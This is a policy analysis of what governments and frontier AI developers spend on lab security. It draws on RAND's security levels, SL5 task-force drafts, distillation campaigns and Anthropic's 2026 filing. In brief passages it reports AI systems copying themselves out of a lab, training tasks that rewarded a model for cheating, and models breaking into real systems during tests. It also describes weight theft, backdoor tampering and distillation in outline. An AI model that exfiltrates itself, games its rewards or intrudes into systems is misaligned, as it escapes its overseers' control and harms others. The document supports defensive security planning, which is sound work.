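# Have governments and AI developers paid for stronger lab security?

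## What lab security protects and how it is graded

Lab security means protecting an AI developer's model weights, research secrets and internal systems from theft or tampering. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Lab security mostly concerns frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

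These companies say their best models need strong protection, and so do two groups outside them. Hawks mainly want to keep rivals, above all China, from getting US AI, while safety advocates mainly want to prevent catastrophic misuse or loss of control. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue on national-security grounds that Washington should stop leaving the security of frontier labs to private business decisions. The newsletter piece *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes a typical safety worry, an AI system that copies itself out of the lab and spreads. The camps overlap a good deal. In the talk *Security*, for example, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group working on the highest grade of protection, cites both Chinese sabotage and loss of control as reasons for stronger security. Strong protection costs money and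 slows research, so these statements are weak evidence of what anyone would give up for it.

### Model weights

A large language model consists of a network design and a long list of numbers. To train it, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the network and repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the model predicts well. The finished list holds the results of nearly everything the developer spent on data, computing power and engineering.

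*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, is the standard work on protecting model weights. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). At that rate, the price of training GPT-4 once would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These prices are for 2023 models, but they show how much less it costs to run a model than to train one. A thief who has the weights doesn't have to assemble everything that went into the model. The thief needs only enough computing power to run it and knowledge of the network design, which RAND thinks the thief might work out from the weights themselves.

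A thief also escapes the owner's supervision. Developers normally keep a model on computers they control and let customers send it requests, so they can filter the requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. They can do none of this to a copy on somebody else's machines, and Thiergart points out that the thief can remove the safety training as well. With some internal models, the thief would not need to. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, notes that developers keep versions without safeguards for testing, along with models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave to study the result. It argues that these deserve stronger protection than the public versions.

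Model weights have some properties that help the defender. They fill terabytes, so a copy in transit is fairly conspicuous. Most employees who use a model don't need to read the file itself, so a company can give them an interface that lets them query the model but not copy it. None of this applies to an open-weight model, because its developer has already published the file for anyone to download.

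### Research secrets and tampering

Knowledge of how to build models is a separate target. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines such secrets as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. A new way of cleaning training data, a method for improving a model after its main training, or a trick for running it more cheaply would all count.

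Better methods substitute for hardware. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing power that language models needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that rate held, a rival two years behind on methods alone would need roughly eight times the computing power to get the same result.

Stolen model weights and stolen training recipes suit different thieves. Weights give a thief a working model immediately. A recipe can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. A criminal gang could therefore do little with a recipe except sell it, while a well-equipped foreign lab might prefer the recipe to the weights.

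Secrets are also much harder to guard. They exist in source code, design documents, chat messages and people's heads, and Thiergart observes that one may be just a couple of lines of code. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which underlies today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. The main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means each researcher learns only what the job requires. This interferes with daily work far more than securing a file does. At the upper levels, RAND's list includes travel restrictions and on-site living quarters.

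Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore drew up a parallel scale for secrets, with the same five classes of attacker as RAND's scale for weights. They accept that a company might reasonably hold its weights to level 4 and its secrets to level 2. When a company or an official cites a level, they usually mean the scale for weights, but it is worth checking.

Protection against tampering needs separate evidence too. An intruder might alter a model and leave it in place, for example by planting a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase. *AI Integrity*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that this danger gets too little attention compared with theft. RAND left it out of its 2024 scale. Many of the controls against theft would presumably help, since a saboteur also has to get in first, but a good rating for protecting weights is only indirect evidence of protection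 against tampering.

### Distillation and misuse through an account

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely use it on their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over competitors who do it without permission. A competitor opens accounts, sends many carefully chosen questions, and trains its own model on the answers, without breaking into a data centre or copying the weights. Its model acquires some of the same abilities in less time and for less money than independent work would take.

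Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, that drew more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI extended the accusation to six companies in a joint advisory. The agencies recommend that developers look for abnormal patterns of use, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share intelligence with other developers and cloud companies.

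Hardly any of those measures would stop someone from stealing model weights, and the controls against theft do little to prevent distillation. RAND lists distillation among its 38 routes of attack, and its level 3 includes a limit on the number of queries from any one login. But Anthropic found a single reseller network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time, and a limit per login is a poor defence against that. RAND says more generally that investment against one category of attack does not compensate for gaps in another. The September advisory counts as government help, but it belongs in a separate category from help with protecting weights.

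A customer can misuse a model through a normal account, without copying anything, by asking it for help with malware or a pathogen. Developers respond by training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and closing accounts. RAND's 2024 report excludes this problem, and the companies treat it separately. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the published safety policies of twelve developers. All twelve policies include safeguards against misuse of a deployed model, and all except that of the South Korean company Naver include security for weights.

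Filters and account bans depend on lab security, but not vice versa. They protect nobody once a thief has the weights, so a developer that takes misuse seriously has a reason to invest in lab security. Its spending on filters still does not count as spending on lab security.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report introduced the scale that almost everyone in this debate now uses. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. It sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time, money and prior access they have for a single operation, then estimated which of the 38 routes to the weights each class could feasibly take. Security level 1 (SL1) is the protection a system needs against the weakest class, and so on up to SL5 for the strongest. Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it.

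| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some skill, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups and rogue employees | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with few resources but good access |
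| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state powers and infrastructure |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with access that the state has built up over decades |

SL1 is ordinary office security. Staff confirm their logins with a second factor, such as a code on a phone, and the company records who opens sensitive files. Much of this comes with any modern cloud service.

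A company at SL2 applies standard security practices throughout its operations. It keeps model weights on servers rather than laptops and has outsiders review its defences. RAND warns that SL2 does not account for insiders, who are among the biggest risks to a system protected only to this level.

SL3 protects the weights against theft by insiders. Employees work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and the most sensitive actions require approval from more than one person. The company also runs a programme to detect staff who may be stealing, and pays an elite outside team to test its defences by attacking them.

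At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software for the most critical protections and moves them into hardware. One typical control is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights. In a hypothetical case, a two-terabyte file would take about 23 days to pass through a link that carries one megabyte a second, which gives the defenders time to notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly over this control, which some thought extremely useful and others thought would not work and would cripple legitimate use. Another typical control is confidential computing, in which the chip keeps the weights encrypted even while the model is running.

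For SL5, the company stores weights on a network with no outside connection, supervises everyone who enters, and matches the protection the US government gives Top Secret material. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach this level, and that reaching it would probably require help from the national-security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart co-leads, said in May 2025 that it hoped to make SL5 an option for US labs within three years. Cost and effort rise steeply from each level to the next.

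Most of the public argument is about the line between SL3 and SL4. That line separates criminals, who have perhaps a million dollars and no government behind them, from states, which can also provide legal cover, intercept communications, and use officers whose job is to recruit employees. Security reviews have put both Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026). A hawk whose main fear is Chinese intelligence will regard SL3 as failure almost by definition. A safety advocate who worries about terrorists using a stolen model can give SL3 some credit, though less if a state might steal the model first and lose control of it.

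The line between SL4 and SL5 is easier to misread because the same country can mount both kinds of attack, so "secure against nation-states" could mean either level. An SL5 operation has a hundred times the budget of an SL4 operation. RAND estimates that a top cyber power can mount more than 100 SL4 operations a year, but only a handful of SL5 operations. Whether a lab needs SL5 therefore depends on whether some government would choose its weights as one of those few targets. Thiergart expects that one would once AI does much of the work of AI research, since the models would then be among the most valuable resources on earth.

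Ratings near the top of the scale also involve a good deal of judgement. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. At the extremes, some believed that the SL3 controls would be enough against any attacker, and others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND accordingly words its claims more cautiously for SL5 than for SL3. It says that an SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. RAND also presents its lists of controls as reference points for security teams, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime.

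The budgets in the table are from 2024 as well, and AI has since made hacking cheaper. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it has shrunk from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours. If a million dollars now buys an attack that once took a state agency, a lab's security level could fall even though its defenses haven't changed. A lab could also overrate its security by counting controls. It might install several SL4 measures and still be at SL3, or well below that if a researcher has left a spare copy of the weights on a poorly guarded machine.

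## What counts as paying, and what the target costs

When statements are weak evidence of what people value, economists look at their choices. Someone who pays $100 for a concert ticket evidently values it at $100 or more, whatever they say about it. Similarly, a government's or AI developer's revealed willingness to pay for lab security is how much it values that security, judged by what it gives up for it rather than by what it says.

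A payment shows only the minimum a company was willing to spend, since one that spends $50 million on guarding its weights might have been ready to spend twice that. A refusal shows that the company thought a measure wasn't worth the price given its beliefs about the threat, which may be wrong. When a company is forced to pay, the payment mostly reveals the preferences of whoever forced it. If a law makes every lab hire an insider-threat team, the legislature deserves the credit, unless the company supported the law beforehand.

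### Forms of payment

Money is the easiest contribution to count, and it covers equipment, buildings, contractors and outside testers. Staff time should be counted separately because experienced security engineers are scarce, and a company that assigns them to guard model weights can't also use them on products. An agency that lends analysts to a lab also contributes staff time, even though no grant appears in any budget.

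Other kinds of payment leave much less of a record. Researchers lose time when they wait for approvals or work without their usual tools. A company loses revenue if it holds back a product until the defences are ready, or refuses to let customers run a model on their own machines. It can also accept a legal duty, for example by supporting a law that requires outside audits. That costs little at first, but the company gives up the freedom to drop the measure later.

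Hawks and safety advocates mostly ask for other people's money, so their own budgets reveal little about how much they value lab security. The trade-offs they would accept are more informative. A hawk who wants the US to stay ahead of China gives up something by accepting slower American research, as does a safety advocate who distrusts the intelligence agencies but accepts their presence inside a lab.

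### Three tests for any item

To count as paying, a measure has to be costly. Renaming an existing policy or pledging to do what the company already does costs nothing. The amount should be judged relative to the payer's budget, since ten million dollars is a major commitment for a small non-profit but negligible for a company that spends billions on chips.

Security spending is additional if it goes beyond what ordinary commercial self-interest would have produced. This is the hardest test to apply, because any owner would take some care of an asset as expensive to produce as a frontier model's weights, and large customers ask about security before they sign.

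Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, guesses in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that commercial incentives might be enough to reach SL3, and SL4 at some companies, but not SL5. If that is about right, reaching SL2 is almost no evidence that a company cares about the public, while paying for SL4 is probably some evidence. A control introduced just before a big customer contract, or just after an embarrassing breach, probably has a commercial motive. A control that irritates customers and staff and that no buyer asked for is more likely to reflect concern for the public.

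A security measure should be judged partly by whether it lasts. A company can announce a strict rule and relax it when a rival releases a better model, and Congress can fund a programme for a single year. Checking again after the next budget, product launch or change of leadership helps show whether a measure has lasted. Buildings and hardware tend to survive these events better than policies do.

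### A ladder of evidence

An item can pass all three tests on paper and still amount to little if nobody carries it out. Evidence of payment gets stronger in steps. For government programmes, the middle steps have fixed legal meanings. An authorisation permits or orders a programme, and an appropriation provides the money for it. Companies have rough equivalents of these steps.

| Rung | Government | Company | What can still go wrong |
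|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Speech, strategy or hearing | Blog post or public pledge | Nobody acts on it |
| Authorisation | Law that permits or orders a programme | Board decision that adopts a standard | Nobody funds it |
| Appropriation | Law that provides the money | Approved budget and headcount | The money goes elsewhere, or posts stay empty |
| Spending | Signed contracts, staff at work | Filled posts, working controls | The controls don't stop an attacker |
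| Verified result | Outside test of what the programme achieved | Outside test of the lab's defences | The test was narrow or is out of date |

The same money may appear on several rungs of the ladder. If a senator proposes $20 million, a bill authorises it, an appropriations act provides it and an agency spends it, the $20 million is counted once, on the highest rung that the records support. The ladder also works badly for lost research time, because nobody votes on a budget for it.

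The top rung is also difficult because testers need an agreed standard to test against. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop at NIST (2026), the US government's standards institute, listed separate talks on an SL5 specification, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for AI data centres. Several standards are still in development, so a claim that a lab "meets SL3" is hard to interpret without knowing whose version the tester used.

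### How long SL4 and SL5 would take

In 2024 RAND listed the measures it thought most urgent, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and cutting the number of people with access. Much of that list comes from SL3. RAND judged most of the measures feasible within about a year for a company that made them a priority, so a company that still lacks them after two years can't easily blame a lack of time.

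Besides extra equipment, RAND's list for SL4 includes four independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3, and a security team that can find unknown software flaws itself. It also includes vetting investors and a rule that preventing leaks comes before other company goals. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience significantly more than lower levels do.

RAND suggested that defences against the most capable states might take five years to develop and deploy, or until about 2029 counting from 2024. Part of the work is research. Labs would need specialised hardware that holds the weights and lets people query a model without being able to copy it, and RAND recommended developing it. RAND also advised companies that need to reach several security levels quickly to start the slowest measures immediately, alongside the basic ones.

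The SL5 Task Force exists to give labs this head start. It began in March 2025 as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, led by Thiergart and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner. Thiergart said it had around 40 members in May 2025. By March 2026 it had a technical group of about 100 people from labs, government and data-centre companies, and a separate group of executives who advised on direction.

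The task force wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to, but they don't have to promise that they will. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology's page on the project, names no funder, so it doesn't show whether labs, foundations or the government pay for the work. MATS, a research training programme where Thiergart mentors, now describes her as chief executive of an "AI Security Tech Lab" called Security Level 5, which is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier labs.

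The group's main product so far is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026). It covers only the requirements that a lab must plan for years ahead. These include buildings that meet US intelligence agencies' standard for secret material, shielded racks that block radio emissions, and chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the surrounding computer. A lab has to negotiate the chip protections with the chipmaker before the design is final. According to the draft, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still fall short, partly because commercial suppliers don't design against physical attack.

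The draft thanks OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, among others, but notes that being listed doesn't imply endorsement. The time they gave counts as payment, though a small one. It helps give the labs the option of stronger security, but they have yet to face most of the cost of putting it in place.

### What SL4 and SL5 would cost in money

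No solid price for SL4 or SL5 is public. Two rough figures are available, and neither would support a budget.

The larger figure comes from a 2025 essay for IFP, the Institute for Progress, by Sella Nevo, who also led RAND's 2024 report. Nevo says full-scale SL5 data centres, owned by the government and run with industry, would require "tens of billions in funding". The essay doesn't separate the cost of security from that of the rest of the facility, and a lab would presumably need much of the building and most of the chips anyway. Nevo also asks for a feasibility study of the construction requirements, which suggests the figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

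Ladish guessed in February 2024 that SL5 would take about a third of the total budget of an AI company or division, and said the estimate was not well calibrated. A share of the budget is an awkward unit because AI budgets have grown so much. Some security costs, such as shielded racks, grow with the number of chips, but others, such as vetting a few hundred people, hardly do. The true share could therefore be well below a third at the largest companies, even if the guess was good when Ladish made it.

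A usable estimate would give the extra cost of a secure facility over an ordinary one, plus the cost of any delay in opening it. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates the cost of delay, although it is about permits and power connections rather than security. In its illustrative example, opening a 100-megawatt US data centre a year late would cost more than $500 million over the centre's life, or over 5 per cent of its total value. At that rate, if secure construction and inspection added six months, the delay alone might cost about $250 million. This is not a forecast, but it suggests that the delay could cost more than the shielding and locks.

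### Why speed may cost more than cash

The same problem appears in daily work. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues puts the weights in enclaves inside a larger network that has no outside connection. It prohibits interactive coding inside an enclave, so engineers can't change code there, see the result and try again. Someone has to test and sign all code before it goes in. Data from outside waits in a separate area for screening, and people review what the automatic filters flag.

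Each enclave must also fit in one building, and data transfers above a low limit travel on encrypted disks. Labs that split training runs across several sites might have to redesign those runs or stop splitting them. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question. They speculate that, as a workaround, labs could physically carry updates between sites once a day.

SL5 may also reduce a lab's revenue. The draft covers training, research and internal use. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart left open whether SL5 would allow any inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. A lab might have to sell a weaker model over the internet and keep its best one inside. The task force replies that SL5 is mainly for a lab close to automating its own research, when more of a model's value would come from internal use than from customers. That would reduce the lost sales, but the lab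 would also lose more from each week of delay.

Supplier controls take time, and extra spending can't easily shorten it. *America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report on what a secure national AI programme would need, warns that moving supply chains to the US will take years, and most advanced chips come from Taiwan. Thiergart thinks labs don't have that long and will have to compensate with other controls.

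Restrictions on staff are probably the most disruptive. Thiergart thinks US security clearances are too slow for the industry, which employs many foreign researchers who would be hard to replace, and expects strict compartmentalisation to bring "prohibitive productivity costs". She also doubts that engineers would move to remote sites beside the data centres. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people could safely have access to the weights, and some wanted the number in the low tens. The restrictions go further for research secrets. The top level of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' scale bars anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, although AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

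Even responding to an alarm takes time away from research. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, notes in *Data Center Security Standards for AI* that lost computing time complicates the decision to contain a suspected breach. If a security team halts a large training run over a false alarm, it wastes hours of expensive computing.

Good design can reduce these losses. RAND expects query-only interfaces to ease the trade-off between access and security, and the SL5 draft keeps quick experiments outside the enclaves so that researchers can still work fast. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that experts who favour strict protection for research secrets did not generally deny its high costs, but disagreed with other experts about whether the benefits justify them. All of this is expert judgement, and any percentage for the slowdown at SL4 or SL5 would be a guess.

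### An invented firm

Suppose a company called Larkfield spends $10 billion a year on research, of which $9 billion goes on computing and $1 billion on research staff. It has a separate security team of 200 people, who each cost $600,000 a year in salary, shares and overheads. The team therefore costs $120 million a year.

Larkfield now adopts controls that slow its research by 5 per cent. If the whole research operation produces 5 per cent less, the company loses $500 million worth of research a year, more than four times the security team's payroll. Any slowdown above 1.2 per cent would cost more than that payroll. A 12-month project would take about 19 days longer with the 5 per cent slowdown.

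The result depends heavily on whether the computers keep doing useful work. If researchers lose 5 per cent of their time but the machines stay busy with equally useful work, the loss is 5 per cent of the staff budget, or $50 million, which is less than the payroll. The actual loss would probably fall between that and the higher figure, since machines can keep running while people wait but may run less valuable experiments. Automated research would move the loss towards the higher figure if the controls slow the AI systems too.

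Spending on security staff may therefore be a smaller burden than the research time lost to security controls, and a company could hire generously while refusing those controls. A company can also easily claim that security has slowed its work, and outsiders would struggle to check. Better evidence would be the time from proposing an experiment to running it, before and after the controls were introduced, or a launch that the company delayed for a stated security reason. Records of exemptions are also useful, because a strict rule slows a company very little if every important project is exempt.

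### When a low budget is rational

A company or government that spends little may have concluded that spending more isn't worth it. RAND takes no position on which models need protection, and notes that this depends partly on whether similar capabilities are already available elsewhere. A thief gains little by stealing a closed model if an open-weight model can do nearly the same things.

The benefit may also be short-lived. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) observes that once a developer has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware and methods improve. Protecting the weights then only delays the capability's spread. A year's delay could be very valuable, but much less so if defenders don't use it to prepare.

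Larkfield's team and its slowdown together cost $620 million a year. Suppose that they cut the annual chance of theft from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, and that a theft would cost the company $5 billion. The expected saving is 6 per cent of $5 billion, or $300 million a year, so Larkfield does better by not buying the protection. But if a theft would also do $20 billion of damage to everyone else, the expected saving to society, including Larkfield, is $1.5 billion a year, which is more than the protection costs.

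In that case the company is acting in its own interest, even though the threat is substantial. IFP gives this as one reason the market provides too little security. Another is competition, since a lab that pays for security when its rivals don't falls behind them.

Several kinds of evidence would help to separate a considered low budget from neglect:

- A written threat assessment that predates the budget and names the attackers the company has decided not to stop. An assessment written after criticism is worth much less.
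- Consistency with the company's other claims. A developer can't tell legislators that its next model could help to build weapons and then defend a small budget on the ground that nobody would gain much from stealing it.
- Completion of the cheap measures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find that the lowest two levels impose little burden, so a company that skips them has probably not done the calculation at all.
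- Spending on options. If a company expects the threat to grow, it should be reserving secure sites and negotiating with chipmakers now, even if it leaves the strictest controls switched off.
- A budget that responds to news, such as a serious breach at a rival or a jump in a model's abilities.

Signs of neglect would include security posts left vacant for a year, known flaws left unfixed, and no record that anyone weighed the risk. The same signs apply to a government agency, which should be able to show that it assessed the threat before it decided not to ask for money.

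A company that blames competition can also be judged by whether it supports a rule that binds its rivals too. If it says it can't afford to move first but lobbies against a common requirement, it undermines its own excuse. Other industries have such rules. In a separate study of security rules in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, RAND found that the overseers had acted because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards.

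## How to read company spending and staffing

A company's accounts group its costs under broad headings such as research, sales and administration. The cost of guarding model weights is spread across several of these, since it includes engineers' pay, software licences, outside testers' fees and part of the price of a data centre. To estimate what a developer pays for lab security, a reader therefore has to start from larger totals, then check the result against what the company has said about its staff.

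Anthropic is the easiest developer to analyze this way. It does little besides frontier AI, so its totals don't include a search engine or a social network. It also published its finances in October 2026 to sell shares to the public.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company has to file a registration document with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it can list its shares in the US. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and added third-quarter results a week later.

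Zhou (2026) reports in *The China Clause* that Anthropic's SEC filing describes model weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft. Anthropic also tells investors that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks without "appropriate safeguards, oversight, and security measures", particularly if someone misuses or replicates it, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

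These warnings are the weakest kind of evidence. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves if investors later sue, so adding another costs almost nothing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. The warning about weights is still useful, because Anthropic can't now defend a small security budget by saying it thought theft by a state was unlikely.

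Nolan also quotes a warning that insurers may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If so, outsiders would bear much of the loss from a stolen model, as in the Larkfield example.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic uses the filing to play down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This is plausible, since a prospectus is meant to sell shares and most buyers don't want to hear that managers will sacrifice profit. That makes the S-1 a poor guide to how much Anthropic would give up. For the same reason, if Anthropic does admit to a sacrifice there, the admission deserves more weight than the same claim in a blog post.

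Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its founders' special share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. Outside shareholders would therefore struggle to force Anthropic to cut security, and it has less excuse than most companies for limiting security to the level that profit alone would justify.

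### How large the budget could be

The totals that Anthropic has published for pay, revenue, cash and computing don't isolate security, but they help to put rough limits on it.

*Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports that Anthropic's pay costs averaged $106,920 per employee per month in the third quarter of 2026. Together with the $1.7 billion total, that implies about 5,300 employees, at about $1.28 million each per year. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) gives revenue per employee of $6.6 million over twelve months. At that rate, Anthropic's revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 alone implies more than 5,000 employees, so the headcount estimate is probably about right.

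The rest of the calculation depends on three assumptions, none of which comes from Anthropic:

- Between 5 and 10 per cent of employees work on security, which gives 265 to 530 people.
- Each of them costs between $600,000 a year, the figure used for the invented firm Larkfield, and the company average of $1.28 million.
- Equipment, software and contractors add nothing at the low end, and as much again as the payroll at the high end.

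The low estimate is 265 people at $600,000 each, or $159 million a year. The high estimate is 530 people at the company average, or $680 million a year. Including equipment and contractors doubles the high estimate to $1.36 billion.

The table compares these estimates with the size of the business, measured as four times the quarterly revenue reported in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The figure for available funds comes from Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) and includes an unused credit line. The figure for commitments due within a year comes from ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

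| Compared with | Amount | Low estimate ($159 million) | High estimate ($1.36 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year's revenue at the third-quarter rate | $67.8 billion | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Available funds on 30 September 2026 | $146.6 billion | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Computing and infrastructure commitments due within 12 months | $70 billion | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| All such commitments | $895.4 billion | 0.02% | 0.15% |

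The high estimate is more than eight times the low one, so the midpoint is too uncertain to quote as Anthropic's security budget. Each of the three assumptions contributes roughly a factor of two to that gap, so the range would shrink by about half if Anthropic disclosed any one of these figures.

The bottom row of the table is the easiest to misuse because it compares one year of security costs with commitments that Rijo describes as running over the next two decades. A critic could divide the two figures and claim that Anthropic spends several thousand times as much on computers as on security. The row above is a fairer comparison because both amounts cover a single year.

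Even the high estimate is far below Ladish's 2024 guess that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. Nolan puts Anthropic's operating expenses at $17.5 billion for the quarter, or $70 billion a year at that rate. A third of that is about $23 billion, 17 times the high estimate, and even 5 per cent, or $3.5 billion, would exceed it. Anthropic's security department is therefore unlikely to be buying security close to SL5, which is consistent with the reviews that put the company at or just below SL3.

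The calculation leaves out security that Anthropic pays for as part of other spending. Anthropic rents much of its computing power. Rijo reports a commitment of about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud, and Fried reports that payments to SpaceX could reach $120.5 billion through 2029. The owners of those data centres guard the buildings and some of the machines, and presumably include the cost in the rent. Anthropic is also building up its own dedicated infrastructure, where any shielding or special hardware would count as construction spending. Actual security spending could therefore exceed the high estimate without any extra staff in the security department.

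### What Anthropic can afford

Anthropic's available funds are more than 100 times the high estimate for a year of security spending. The company had a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but ABC News reports that $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements. That adjustment has almost no bearing on whether the company could hire more security engineers.

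Anthropic's operating loss is a better guide. Rijo reports that it was $567 million in the third quarter, after a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. That charge alone is more than the high estimate for a year of security. In the second quarter, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million.

This evidence doesn't show willingness to pay, but it does mean that if Anthropic lacks an affordable control, such as a larger insider-threat team, a shortage of money is unlikely to be the reason. It is more likely that engineers are scarce, that the control would slow research, or that the company judged it not worth the trouble.

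### The engineers Anthropic moved in 2026

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a firmer number, about 150 product engineers whom the company temporarily moved to security, reliability and privacy. The move was part of a company-wide effort to harden Anthropic's defences, which the security team began in early April and which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it returned to its old work, and most had met them by early summer.

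At Kabir's average, 150 engineers cost about $48 million for three months. Some of that went on reliability and privacy, so the security share was smaller. But the figure leaves out the cost of the researchers and the paused features. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was $11.6 billion. If the pause had cost it 1 per cent of that, to take an illustrative figure, the loss would have been $116 million, more than twice the engineers' pay. The engineers' pay may therefore be the smaller part of the total cost.

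This was real spending, and stronger evidence than anything in the risk warnings. It is less clear how much of it went beyond what Anthropic would have spent out of self-interest. Anthropic says that its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that its internal use of AI agents had outgrown its usual ways of controlling access. Even a company with no interest in the public good would worry about both. The effort began before July 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, so it wasn't a response to that embarrassment. But Anthropic was also heading towards a share sale, which gave it a commercial reason to prevent breaches that might put off investors.

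Most of the people went back to their old jobs, so an analyst shouldn't count all 150 as permanent security staff. Some of what they built may last longer. Anthropic says that it cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data, and that its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default. Both changes would make the weights harder to copy. An analyst could check whether the number of accounts has risen again since the teams returned to their old jobs.

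The same announcement covers other measures that don't belong in this total. In April Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month because some of them rewarded the model for cheating. After the July disclosure it paused tests of its models' hacking skills while it improved the isolation of the test systems. These measures took research time, and a safety advocate may value them highly, but they mainly concern how the models behave and whether they can escape. Some controls also improve lab security, since blocking outgoing traffic hinders both a thief and an escaping model. An analyst can count such a control as lab security as long as it isn't also counted under another heading.

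### Work that isn't protection of weights

A large security department may have few people guarding the lab. In a job advert, Anthropic describes a compliance team in its security department. The team works out what regulators and customers expect, directs colleagues to meet those requirements, earns security credentials, and answers questions from auditors and customers. Some of this improves security, since a company may have to fix a weakness to earn a credential. Much of it also helps win contracts, so any software company with large customers would do it.

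Other members of a security department protect the product. They look for flaws in the app, stop criminals from taking over customers' accounts, and keep customers' data separate. Suppose a developer reports 400 security staff, of whom a fifth work on compliance and two-fifths on products. That leaves 160 people to protect the weights, research secrets and internal systems. Staff often do several of these jobs, so a range is usually a better estimate than a single number.

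Safety spending causes similar confusion. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes two standards that the company activated together, one to prevent misuse of a deployed model and the other to stop people from stealing the weights. If a company gives one total for both, the part spent on filtering users' requests should not count as spending on lab security.

Acting against distillation can cost a developer a lot of revenue. Fried reports that 5 to 7 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules, and that some outside experts think much of this was distillation. That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, more than the high estimate for a full year of security spending. If Anthropic closed all those accounts and lost the revenue, it would be giving up a lot of money to protect its models'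 abilities without making the weights any harder to steal. Anthropic also has a conflict of interest, because it earns money from these customers until it catches them.

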